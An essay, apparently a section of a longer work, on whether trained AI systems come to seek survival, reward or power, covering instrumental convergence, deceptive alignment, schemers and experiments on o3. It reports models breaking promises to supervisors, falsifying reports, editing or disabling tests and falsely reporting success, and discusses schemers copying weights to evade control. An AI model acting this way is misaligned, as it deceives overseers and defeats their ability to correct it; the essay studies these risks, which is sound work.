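This supports the argument about copying, since nobody wrote these programs to reproduce, yet replicators took over. Whether that happens depends heavily on the rules of the world the programs run in. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, in which the shortest replicator they could write was 60 bytes long. No replicators arose in billions of executions, even in a variant that allows one of 25 bytes, although replicators that the researchers inserted often took over.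 In another language, where a single byte can copy itself, replicators took over within 1,000 rounds in almost every run.

The failed runs also matter for the survival view. In 60 per cent of the main runs, the pool lasted all 16,000 rounds without a takeover. It was a lasting system by any ordinary standard, even though nothing in it was preserving itself or spreading.

### Evolving without a reward

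*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a project at Harvard's Kempner Institute that looked for behaviour more complicated than copying a string. The project simulated animals, or "agents", each with a small neural network that turns what it senses into an action, such as moving, eating or reproducing. Each agent needs water, energy and "biomass", the material that agents are made of. An agent with enough to spare can produce a child, whose network is a copy of its parent's with small random changes. Agents die of thirst, hunger or old age, and in some experiments they can kill one another.

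The agents receive no reward, and their networks don't learn during their lives. In the institute's own account, *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026), project leader Aaron Walsman explains that agents change only through mutation. There is no objective, but the selection criterion is leaving children that live long enough to have children themselves.

One of the worlds has a beach next to the sea. In a typical run, agents with no sense of direction multiplied in the water and sometimes wandered onto land. They couldn't find their way back, so they died there and left their biomass behind. After 50,000 steps, the uneaten biomass on land had nearly doubled, and too little remained in the water to support the population. The last agent died after about 185,000 steps.

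Agents with a built-in compass often did better. Some evolved to walk inland, eat what the dead had left and return to the water. The researchers counted a run as showing this behaviour if the uneaten biomass on land fell by at least 10 per cent from its peak. They ran each combination four times, for up to two million steps:

| Width of the world in squares | With a compass: foraged inland | Died out | Without a compass: foraged inland | Died out |
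|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 512 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 64 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

Four runs is a small sample, but a larger set of runs at two of these sizes showed the same pattern. Populations in the 128-square world died out at about 25 times the rate of those in the 512-square world. Walsman attributes this to large populations being less likely to be wiped out early, which gives useful behaviour time to become established.

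The results help to answer the objection that "survivors survive" is an empty claim. The claim alone doesn't predict round trips between land and sea, but someone who also knew where the food and water were, and that the agents had compasses, might have predicted them. In another world, agents that could see their surroundings became efficient killers. In the largest version of that world, they attacked about a quarter as often as blind agents but made about three times as many kills per attack.

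However, 20 of the 40 populations in the table died out. Selection among individuals favours those that reproduce well in the water, even if their descendants' deaths on land later wipe out the population. If the purpose of these populations was to persist, half of them failed. It would be more natural to say that the populations had no purpose, and that traits spread within them for as long as they lasted.

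The agents themselves need not aim at survival either. An agent that has evolved to reach the sea by walking west would presumably go on walking west if somebody moved the sea to the east. It would then resemble the plankton that steer by light, with a habit that evolved because it usually helped. (People, too, often knowingly pursue things that don't increase their number of descendants.)

### Why almost any goal favours staying on

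An agent that can foresee the results of its actions might try to survive for a different reason, because survival helps it achieve its goals. For example, a program that manages a diary can't prevent double bookings after somebody has switched it off. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that goal-directed systems would tend to protect themselves, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012. He argued that certain means, including self-preservation and resources, are useful for so many different final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them, a thesis he called *instrumental convergence*. The argument doesn't depend on ancestors or copies, so it would apply even to the first machine of its kind.

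*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) made part of the idea precise by counting goals. It represents a goal as a *reward function*, which gives a number to every state the agent could be in. If the agent cares about its average reward over unlimited time, only the state or cycle of states it ends up in matters.

Suppose that shutdown leads an agent to one permanent outcome, and that staying on lets it reach any of three others. If each of the four is equally likely to be the best by the agent's standards, staying on is the better choice three times in four. If staying on lets it reach n outcomes, the fraction is n/(n + 1), so with 99 outcomes it is 99 per cent.

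We can reach the same figure without assuming anything about the size of the rewards. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 10 in 6 of these, and another outcome gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, whatever the initial rewards, at least as many rearrangements of them favour ending up elsewhere as favour shutdown, provided the agent has somewhere else to stay.

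They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If moving left would run the player into a ghost and end the game, most reward functions favour another direction, because thousands of other final outcomes are open only to a player who is still alive. This is true even though most of those reward functions are unrelated to the game's usual score.

The theorem assumes perfect choices in a finite world. Real AI systems rarely choose perfectly, although Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over. The theorem also doesn't account for delay, and an impatient agent might accept an immediate reward even if it led to shutdown later.

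The count also depends on how we divide the outcomes. Turner and colleagues treat shutdown as a state in which nothing more happens, but the rest of the world carries on. If a filter whose goal was to reduce fraud could choose which of three successors would replace it, shutdown would lead to three outcomes, as many as staying on. If all six were equally likely to be best, staying on would be right only half the time.

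### Which goals are likely

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent, "Sia", if we knew nothing about its desires. He treats Sia's desires as a random draw from all possible desires, in which no outcome is more likely than any other to please Sia. In a one-off decision, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of any two options. For example, if Sia can only allow or resist shutdown, it is equally likely to do either.

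In decisions with several stages, by contrast, Gallow finds that Sia will tend to favour options that lead to more choices later, which agrees with the count of three in four. However, he denies that this amounts to a tendency to survive. He imagines Sia choosing between a safe option, which ends the game, and Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. Each time Sia plays and survives, the same choice comes up again.

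Suppose the game has at most three rounds. Sia then has four possible plans: stop at once, or play once, twice or three times. If each plan is equally likely to suit Sia's desires, there is a three in four chance that Sia will start by pulling the trigger. The arithmetic is the same as in the shutdown example, but here it favours risking death. The count supports keeping options open, which coincides with staying alive only in some situations.

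Gallow does find some support for another item on Bostrom's list, the preservation of one's goals. Suppose that Sia can keep its present desires and then choose between prizes A and B, or adopt new desires that would make it choose A. Two of the three possible results require it to keep its desires. If each result is equally likely to be best by its present standards, it should keep them two times in three. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. Either way, a goal can be preserved without preserving the system that has it. If a filter had the goal of reducing fraud, for example, replacing it with a better filter with the same goal might serve that goal.

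Something can also be useful without being worth pursuing. Gallow would find it helpful to be a billionaire but is not at all likely to try to become one, because trying would take time and might fail. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad also distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent from the claim that the agent will seek it. An agent may also want something only moderately. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a state can seek power without trying to destroy every competitor, since it may care somewhat about the welfare of people elsewhere.

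The biggest weakness in all these calculations is the assumption that every goal is equally likely. Gallow calls it a fair objection that training a system for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task than any of countless other things, but he sets the point aside. Turner and colleagues note that designers try to choose good rewards, but warn that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage a harmful pursuit of power.

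Training can change these numbers a lot. If it makes shutdown 70 per cent likely to be the best of the four outcomes, and each of the others 10 per cent likely, then staying on is the right choice only 30 per cent of the time. If the training instead consists of long tasks that a shutdown would ruin, that figure could be well above 75 per cent. We can't learn which case is closer to the truth by counting possible goals. Gallow concludes that we need careful empirical work on what AI systems are likely to want, and whether they will want anything at all.

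### A means is not an end

Even if nearly every goal did favour survival, it wouldn't follow that survival was the real goal. Freestone replies that survival has priority because a system can survive without pursuing anything else, but can't pursue anything else without surviving. Other goals do depend on survival in this way, but that only makes it a precondition. A novelist has to breathe in order to write, and can breathe without writing, but we wouldn't conclude that novels are for the sake of breathing.

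*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) applies Aristotle's idea of *hypothetical necessity* to AI systems. Something is hypothetically necessary if it is required only for a given end, as bricks and beams are if there is to be a house. For Fourie, AI systems are artefacts whose ends come from outside, through design, training and use. Once people give such a system an end that takes a long time to achieve, staying in operation may become necessary in the same way, even if nobody asked for it.

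Fourie adds that similar behaviour can arise by accident, and uses Aristotle's example of a man who goes to market and happens to meet someone who owes him money. A user's request, a program's training and the layout of a computer network might together happen to keep the program running, even though nothing it was doing required this. He concludes that people should manage instrumental goals as normal features of complex artefacts, and not expect to eliminate them as if they were software bugs.

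The account explains well why survival can be a predictable aim without being a final one. But calling survival "necessary" overstates the case, since a system can sometimes achieve its end by letting a replacement take over. If the need to survive depends on the end, changing the end can remove that need. Fourie suggests something similar when he proposes shorter planning horizons, since a program that has to finish its work in the next second has little reason to survive until next year.

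To tell whether a system's goal is survival or something that survival helps it achieve, we can also look at what it does when the two conflict. A torpedo has to stay in one piece until it reaches the ship, and then it blows itself up. If survival were its real goal, it would turn away before impact.

A defender might answer that the lasting system is the torpedo's *design*, which survives because navies order more of the torpedoes that explode on target. That may well be true, but it replaces the argument about means with the argument about copying, and we learn nothing new from it about what the torpedo in the water is steering towards.

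### Wheat and the spam filter

Feeding people is one of the ways wheat spreads, because grain is the plant's seed and farmers sow the varieties that yield plenty of it. Grain is therefore hardly a by-product, though Squishy Computer is right that a farmer's wish for grain doesn't by itself determine what wheat is for. "Wheat is for making more wheat" leaves out how feeding people helps wheat spread, and the same description would fit the weeds in the field equally well.

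One could also describe the company's copying of its most successful spam filter as survival and replication, but that description fits a strict filter as well as a lenient one. Predicting that the filter would become lenient requires knowing why the company keeps some versions and drops others, which the selection view already explains.

The survival view is more useful when a system lasts for reasons unrelated to its job. Suppose one version of a fraud filter stores customers' settings in a format that no other version can read. The company may keep it for years because replacing it is a nuisance, even though a rival would block more fraud and lose fewer customers. The format would then pass into later versions because it discourages replacement, without anyone planning this or the filter having any wish to survive. An engineer who asked only how well the filter did its job might never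 notice why the company still used it.

The argument about means doesn't apply to this filter, because none of its decisions is about whether to stay on. A program that carried out long tasks and could affect whether somebody switched it off might have a reason to prevent that, depending on what it was trying to achieve and whether it could leave the work to a successor.

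## Whether a trained system acquires the goal it was selected by

Training shapes what a system tries to achieve, but it doesn't simply copy the objective into the system. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a video game in which it earned a reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a famous case of a system that does the right thing for the wrong reason.

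This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The reward matched what the makers wanted, which was for the agent to collect the coin.

Researchers disagree about what goals the same kind of training would give a more capable system. Some expect it to seek reward for its own sake. Others think reward only builds habits and drives, each tied to the situations in which it formed. Still others think the system could end up with almost any goal, as long as pursuing it scored well in training.

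### Cheese in the corner

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) describes a similar experiment with a tiny network that learned to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right. When the experimenters put the cheese elsewhere, the network went straight past it to the top-right corner. It had apparently learned to go to that corner first and look for cheese only after getting there.

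In training, that rule earned exactly as much reward as "get the cheese", and "get the cheese if it is in the top right, and otherwise avoid it" would have earned the same. The reward therefore could not favour any of the three. Which one the network learned depended on how easily this kind of network learns each rule, and Kokotajlo says that predicting this is still more of an art than a science.

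Training is a search through settings of the parameters, and in 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues considered the more worrying possibility that the program it finds might itself carry out searches. Such a program would predict the results of possible actions and choose the best by some standard of its own. They called it a "mesa-optimiser", though *learned optimiser* is plainer. The maze network need not be one, because a fixed rule about corners would explain what it did. A learned optimiser's goal would only need to agree with the objective in situations that came up in training, and the optimiser could find new ways of reaching that goal.

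*Risks from Learned Optimization* describes *deceptive alignment*. Suppose a learned optimiser has a goal that extends beyond training and understands that it is being trained. It then has a reason to score well, because a low score would lead training to change its goal. Its makers would learn nothing about that goal from its good behaviour during training.

### What reward does to the weights

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues against expecting systems trained by reward to come to want reward. Turner calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. A person who optimised for reward would be happy to skip the pizza if their brain produced the reward for eating it anyway.

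Much of the argument depends on where reward appears in the mathematics. In a simple reinforcement learning rule, the weights change by η(R − b)∇ln π(a). The reward R affects how far the weights move, but the system does not need to perceive it.

For example, suppose a robot collects litter, and whether it closes its gripper depends on two internal signals. x₁ is 1 when there is litter ahead, and x₂ is 1 when the robot expects a reward. The robot closes its gripper with probability π = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and w₁ and w₂ are the signals' weights. Both weights start at 0, so π is 0.5. If the robot picks up some litter and earns 1 more than average, each weight rises by η(1 − π) times its signal, where η is the step size. With η at 0.5, w₁ rises by 0.25. If the robot has no concept of reward, x₂ is 0, so w₂ stays at 0. The reward has strengthened the robot's habit of picking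 up litter but not an interest in reward, because the robot had none.

Suppose the robot discovers a button that delivers reward. Turner sees no reason for it to press the button, since none of its past decisions were about reward. It might even avoid the button, because pressing it would turn the robot into one that presses the button and leaves the litter on the ground.

Textbooks contain theorems in which reinforcement learning ends up maximising reward. Turner replies that these theorems assume the system tries every action. If they applied to people, everyone would eventually learn to cross the world for cocaine. But people can decide never to try cocaine, and then it never reinforces their behaviour.

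Turner has since conceded that part of this argument doesn't apply to language models, which are trained on text about reward before any reinforcement learning begins. In the robot example, x₂ may be active from the start. Each success would then raise both weights by 0.25, so the reward would not favour the litter habit over the interest in reward.

Errors in the reward can separate the two. Suppose a faulty sensor also rewards the robot for closing its gripper on nothing, and the robot has learned this. With no litter ahead, x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, so only w₂ rises. Such errors matter a great deal in the arguments about larger systems.

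### Sugar, contraception and the ancestors

Turner argues that engineers who keep selecting systems for high reward won't necessarily end up with systems that want reward, because the same reasoning would "prove" that people want genetic fitness. Natural selection favoured fitness for billions of years, yet people use contraception, and they eat far more sugar than is good for them because sweetness once went along with scarce nutrition. Hardly any men donate sperm as often as clinics allow, though doing so would give them more descendants.

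One clear counterexample refutes the general claim that a system seeks whatever it was selected for, but it doesn't show how often or how badly the claim fails. Critics of the analogy have two good points here.

Most people still have children, even though contraceptives are widely available and the desires that lead people to have children evolved before anyone knew about genes. The world population is more than eight billion, and women have a little over two children on average, though that number is falling. A system can therefore want something other than what it was selected for and still behave fairly closely in line with the selection criterion for a long time, though how closely depends on how much its surroundings change.

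The AI researcher Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that evolution and gradient descent work differently. Evolution changes genes, which build a brain that then spends decades learning, whereas gradient descent directly adjusts the weights that produce the behaviour. An online essay, *Two notions of a goal*, makes the related point that people are born with few goals, such as suckling, and learn most of their goals from feedback. On Pope's account, people like ice cream because their brains reward them when they eat it. That is new training on new experience, so the lesson for developers is to be careful about what they reward.

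This seems right about ice cream, but it only moves the mismatch to the inborn response to sugar. Selection also produced that response, and sweetness triggers it whether or not the food is healthy. Developers are in a better position, since they can inspect a reward and rewrite it when it goes wrong.

If learning within a lifetime is the closer comparison, the evidence is mixed. Kokotajlo observes that most people aren't obsessed with their own reinforcement, and that the nearest cases are drug addicts and egoists who put their own happiness above everything. But Turner admits in a footnote that most people who weren't very hungry would choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure. That preference seems rather like reward optimisation, although Turner is unsure how pleasure relates to the brain's reward signal.

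Our ancestors couldn't have aimed at genetic fitness, because nobody had the concept. But a language model has read thousands of pages about graders and rewards, so the fact that people don't seek fitness is weak evidence that the model won't seek reward.

### The behavioural selection model

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) fit the rival answers into a single scheme in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They argue that we should expect a system to have whatever motives lead to behaviour that causes those motives to be kept.

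Suppose the email company trains an AI agent to write code for its spam filter. The agent's reward is the number of tests its code passes, plus a score from another model that judges the code. The scheme applies as follows:

1. Divide what drives the agent into *cognitive patterns*, meaning computations inside it that affect its actions. One might be "if a test looks broken, write code that recognises the test".
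2. Define a pattern's *influence* as how much the agent's actions depend on it. Selection raises the influence of some patterns and lowers that of others.
3. Draw a graph of causes. The agent's code leads to passed tests and a good score from the judge, these lead to reward, and reward leads training to strengthen the patterns responsible. Those patterns then have influence after release, which has consequences of its own.
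4. Take a possible motive and ask how far the actions it favours would cause it to have influence after release. That is its fitness.
5. Adjust for the *prior*, which covers every other reason why training might be more likely to produce one motive than another.

Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that engineers could measure a pattern's influence by disabling it and seeing what changes. Suppose that, 90 per cent of the time, the agent responds to a broken test by writing code to recognise that test, and that disabling the pattern lowers this to 50 per cent. The measure they propose, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is then 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. If disabling the pattern made no difference, it would be 0.

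A "motive" in this scheme is any pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to some result, even one as simple as every opening bracket having a closing one. Mallen and Shlegeris describe behaviour in order to predict it, much as Dennett does, and don't claim that anything inside the network looks like a desire.

A motive can be fit even if what the agent wants doesn't cause selection, but how fit it is depends on what the agent can do. Suppose the agent wants a high number in the log file that records its rewards. Passing tests raises both the reward and that number, so the agent will do well in training. But if it finds a way to edit the log directly, it will get what it wants without earning any reward, and training will stop strengthening the motive.

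### Three kinds of motive that do equally well

If reward is all that determines selection, three kinds of motive can be as fit as possible:

| Motive | Why it does well in training | Likely behaviour after release |
|---|---|---|
| *Fitness-seeking*: wants reward, or influence itself | It aims at selection or a close cause of it | Probably keeps doing whatever would earn reward or keep it in use |
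| *Scheming*: wants some later result | It needs influence to bring that result about | Tries to gain lasting power |
| A mixture of drives | Each drive earns reward in its own situations | Depends on the drives, and may closely resemble training |

All three would look the same during training, because each would produce whatever behaviour scores best. They would behave differently afterwards, and Mallen and Shlegeris consider schemers by far the most dangerous, since power is useful for almost any long-term goal.

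Developers can sometimes tell them apart earlier with an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer the system a high reward for doing something harmful. A system that wants reward should accept, even if it knows the developers will then train the behaviour away, while one that wants influence after release should refuse to avoid revealing its goal.

Schemers have a weakness too, because they might give up some reward if they could achieve their aims by copying their weights to another computer or making a deal with their developers. They might also mistake a trap for a real opportunity and get caught.

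The motive the company wants, to write good code that stops fraud, does not appear in the table. It would be as fit as the others if the tests were perfect. But if a faulty test fails any code that lets through a genuine charity's appeal, an agent that cares about doing the job properly will score lower than one that cares about the score. The company can fix the tests. It can also tell the agent during training that exploiting the tests is allowed, so that an agent that follows instructions will score well too. This method is called *inoculation prompting*.

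The company will also test the agent before releasing it, and this changes which motives are selected for. An agent that misbehaves when a test tempts it to won't be released. Repeated testing should therefore favour the intended motive, but it also favours any schemer good enough to pass, and developers who retrain the agent after every failure may just teach it to recognise tests.

### How many flawed tests does it take?

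Training probably won't find the fittest motive. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish reinforcement learning without ever trying some of the cheats that would have earned reward, so the models stay closer to the human writing they first learned to imitate. This raises the prior probability of ordinary motives, including the intended one. A single general motive might have an advantage over many special ones because it takes fewer parameters to represent. One argument for expecting schemers, which seek reward as a means to a long-term goal, is that there are vastly more long-term goals than ways of wanting reward. Critics reply that counting goals means little without knowing which ones a network learns easily. Pressure for speed favours habits, because a model can follow a habit without working out what the grader wants.

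Mallen and Shlegeris compare the effect of reinforcement learning on an agent's motives to updating odds on evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds before training favour the intended motive over reward-seeking by 100 to 1, and that they double in favour of reward-seeking each time the agent exploits a flawed test. After three such tests the odds are 100 to 8, which still favours the intended motive by about 12 to 1. Reward-seeking becomes more likely after the seventh test, and after the tenth the odds are 100 to 1,024, or about 10 to 1 in its favour.

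A mixture could exploit the tests too. Imagine an agent with the intended motive plus a separate trick for each flawed test. It gains the same doubling every time, but suppose each extra trick makes training 1.5 times less likely to produce it. Its odds against the plain intended motive then grow by a factor of 2/1.5, or about 1.33, per test:

| Flawed tests exploited | Reward-seeking, relative to the intended motive | Mixture, relative to the intended motive |
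|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.08 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 1.3 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 18 |
| 12 | 41 | 32 |
| 15 | 328 | 75 |

With ten flawed tests, reward-seeking is ahead of the intended motive but still behind the mixture. It passes the mixture at the twelfth test because it doesn't need a new trick for every flaw. The numbers are made up, but the example shows why the variety of flaws matters. Mallen and Shlegeris think it quite plausible that developers will use only a handful of kinds of reward, in which case one drive for each kind might be enough.

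*Physics of RL*, an essay of March 2026, reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed model. The model classes each attempt at a task as reward-seeking or not, lets each approach improve with use, and lets improvement on one task carry over to similar ones. In simulations, reward-seeking could win from a very low prior if the training tasks were varied enough, provided that it gave an advantage on average and carried over at least as well as skills specific to one task. Each tenfold drop in the prior multiplied the number of tasks needed by roughly the same factor, so if a prior ten times lower required twice as many tasks, one a hundred times lower would require about four times as many. The essay calls its assumptions unrealistic and proposes experiments to check them.

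In all these calculations, a flaw has no effect if the agent never tries to exploit it. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes how the strategies a model uses first can be reinforced, so that it uses them more and they are reinforced further. The result of training therefore depends partly on how the model behaves at the start. An agent that is caught using a crude trick early in training may never try the subtler version that would have worked.

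In April 2025, Kokotajlo and two colleagues each estimated how likely various goals were to feature prominently in an imaginary AI that could do the work of a research engineer. Their estimates for seeking reward or reinforcement differed widely, at 50, 5 and 20 per cent. But they gave 80, 90 and 80 per cent to the AI pursuing one goal in some circumstances and another in others. Kokotajlo's example is an AI that ignores its written principles and seeks reward 95 per cent of the time, but obeys the principles when they clearly forbid something. He compares it to a person who thinks only about their career until they see a child drowning.

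### Choosing between the grader and the makers

A system whose goal is to satisfy its grader and one whose goal is to do what its makers intend will behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the makers intend. As with the cheese, someone has to test the system in a situation where the two goals lead to different behaviour to tell which one it has.

Much of the newest evidence comes from o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025. Researchers have studied versions of it saved during its capability training, before any safety training. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that, over part of the capability training, the model increasingly reasoned about how its tasks were graded, rewarded or overseen. The increase appeared in alignment tests, capability tests and games.

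*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* (2026) describes a simple test in which the instructions ask for one kind of number, odd or even, and a hint indicates that the grader rewards the other. A late version of o3 followed the hint more often than an early one, and more often than the o3 that OpenAI released. It even decoded the hint from Brainfuck, a programming language famous for being almost unreadable. It sometimes followed the hint even when the instructions said that doing so would be misaligned. When the instructions said that people would review its reasoning if it followed the hint, it sometimes concluded that this was a bluff.

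This comes close to Turner's definition, since the model gives up the task to get the reward. But the model can tell that it may be in a test. Højmark and colleagues quote one model's statement that it should side with users because graders will reward that.

They avoid this by changing what the model believes, without putting anything in the prompt:

1. Another language model writes thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and papers, in which the grader prefers one thing and some other party prefers the opposite. In one set, the grader likes double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leaders like single ones.
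2. The researchers train one copy of the model on this set, and a second copy on a set with the preferences swapped.
3. Both copies do the same tasks, and the researchers compare how often each uses double quotation marks.

If the first copy uses them more, the model is following the grader's preferences. The documents never describe an AI acting on these preferences, so the model can't simply be imitating what it has read. The team added the second party because, in early trials, one model trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that European law required a certain style and inferred that the leaders must want it too.

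To check the method, the team trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. The method mostly identified whom each version had been trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The original model already favoured the grader, so the team may not have trained this version hard enough.

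Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four versions of o3, from early to late in its capability training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew in every pairing, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leaders or the European Union. Its choices between two parties other than the grader, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed much less, so the model had not just become more obedient to everyone it read about.

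The most striking result concerns honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and then can't finish the job without it. This table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

When the model believed that the grader wanted the task finished, its odds of breaking a promise rose by a factor of about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. In each case, according to the documents, OpenAI's leaders wanted the opposite. The pattern was the same in a second task, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator.

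The late version's usual rate of broken promises was already close to 87 per cent, so it would be wrong to conclude that the documents taught it to break them. It did become much more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced the number of broken promises, perhaps because both contained so much about honesty.

The team also tested two models that had learned to cheat by editing test files when Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained them on coding tasks. On one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for the cheating version of Kimi K2.5. The documents didn't mention editing test files, so the training seems to have taught something more general than how to edit them.

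The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. The researchers also had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked, so failing to find reward-seeking in a new model might only mean the documents were poor. But a fixed habit can't explain the late version's behaviour, because a model that broke promises out of habit would break them whatever it believed about the grader.

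Aiming to satisfy a grader is different from aiming for the reward signal itself. In 2024, Anthropic researchers gave a version of the company's model Claude the chance to rewrite its own reward function, and it did so in well under 1 per cent of trials. Turner's prediction that trained systems won't mainly pursue the reward signal has therefore held up better than the broader idea that their goals won't involve how they are scored.

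### Reflexes and hidden aims

These experiments resemble training, and models may behave differently elsewhere. In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2026) distinguishes reflexes instilled by reward from the flexible pursuit of reward. A common complaint about Anthropic's Claude Opus models is that they exaggerate how much of a job they have finished. According to nostalgebraist, Opus readily agrees that a user dislikes this, but it is nearly impossible to get it to stop. A system trying to please the user, or even to fool a careless judge, would change its approach, whereas one acting on reflex would carry on.

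An author of the o3 study replied that models do adapt to what they think the grader wants. nostalgebraist already believed this, and added that the behaviour a user sees depends on the context. If both are right, reward-seeking is one of a mixture of drives in these models. Mallen and Shlegeris give another example, an Anthropic model that cared about cheating when writing code but behaved well in chat.

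How long a model works alone may also matter. A reader of nostalgebraist's essay described telling a model to keep going until several hundred tests passed, and returning hours later to a report of success. The model had disabled 15 of the tests as impossible and written the expected answers to 10 others directly into the code. The reader saw little of this when checking the work often.

It is harder to tell whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues say their method can't distinguish the two. In the discussion of the odd-and-even experiment, one reader argued that a schemer would probably not take such obvious bait, because developers can easily get rid of the behaviour. One of the experimenters answered that nothing in the model's training so far had penalised it for looking misaligned, so even a schemer would have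 had little reason to hide. The experimenter still doubted that this model was pursuing a secret long-term goal, because it wasn't capable enough for long tasks.

### Motives that change after training

Mallen has since acknowledged that the behavioural selection model leaves out two things that may matter more than anything in it. One is reflection, since a system that can think about its own drives might revise them, as people sometimes do when they take up a philosophy or a religion. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI might reason its way to moral views that its developers didn't intend and its training didn't reward.

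The other is cultural change. Many copies of a model may share a memory that each can read and add to, and what they write there can change how they behave without changing any weights. Suppose one copy of the email company's agent leaves a note explaining how to fool a certain test. Every later copy that reads the note can use the trick, even if training gave none of them the habit, and copies are likely to keep a note that helps them score well.

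## Whether selection among AI systems favours self-preservation and copying

Some researchers expect selection to act on AI systems themselves, as it can on the notes that copies of a model share. If the systems that are hardest to switch off and spread fastest become the most common, AI systems could come to preserve and copy themselves without anyone asking them to.

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made the best-known case for this in 2023. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), summarise it in two steps:

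1. AI development will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, because AI systems differ, later ones keep features of earlier ones, and some spread more than others.
2. Natural selection usually produces selfish behaviour. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as when animals help their relatives or get help in return, and Hendrycks doubts that these will exist for AI systems more advanced than people.

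A system is "selfish" here if its behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. Hendrycks thinks competition will produce selfish AI systems, because companies and governments will adopt the most effective agents to beat their rivals, and he expects those agents to be deceptive and to seek power. Software also copies itself much faster than animals breed, so many generations could pass in a short time.

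Suppose two bookkeeping programs do equally good work, but one is easy to remove and the other is hard to remove because its customers' payrolls have come to depend on it. Each year, 25 per cent of the companies still using the first program drop it, compared with 5 per cent for the second. After ten years, about 56 of every 1,000 companies that installed the first program will still have it, compared with 599 of every 1,000 for the second. New companies that copy what others use will then mostly install the program that is hard to remove.

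### Breeding and going feral

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They rely on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In the clearest cases, parents pass on their traits with high but imperfect accuracy, small changes have small effects on fitness, and success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they don't mutate, though some spread better than others.

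AI development also differs from the clearest cases of natural selection. Developers borrow ideas from their rivals, so lines of descent mix, and a new version may change a lot from the last. The most important difference, according to Boudry and Friederich, is that people with some foresight decide which changes to try and which systems to keep. Choosing which systems to keep matters more than choosing which changes to try. A breeder who keeps only the gentlest puppies, for example, will end up with gentle dogs even if every mutation is random.

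They accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". The first step of the argument uses Lewontin's minimal definition, which covers dog breeding. The second step is true of evolution in the wild but not always of dog breeding, since breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from reproducing.

On this view, today's AI systems are *domesticated*, meaning that people control their reproduction. Animals *go feral* when they escape that control. How domesticated systems turn out depends on what their breeders want, so they can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

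The criticism of the second step is fair, but the conclusion about breeders is too strong. People make every decision in the bookkeeping example, yet the trait that spreads is one that no customer wants. Darwin called a related process "unconscious selection", in which people change a breed by favouring some animals without planning the result. Knowing that people control copying therefore isn't enough to predict which traits will spread. We also need to know whether people tend to keep the systems that are hard to get rid of.

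Boudry and Friederich consider whether markets might breed selfish AI by accident. They point to aviation, which became safer under fierce competition because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the bankruptcy of the airline, Pan Am. They concede that AI has many more uses than aircraft or nuclear reactors, which makes its failures harder to list in advance, and that engineers understand how it works less well. They don't think either difference favours selfishness, since farmers bred docile animals for thousands of years without knowing genetics.

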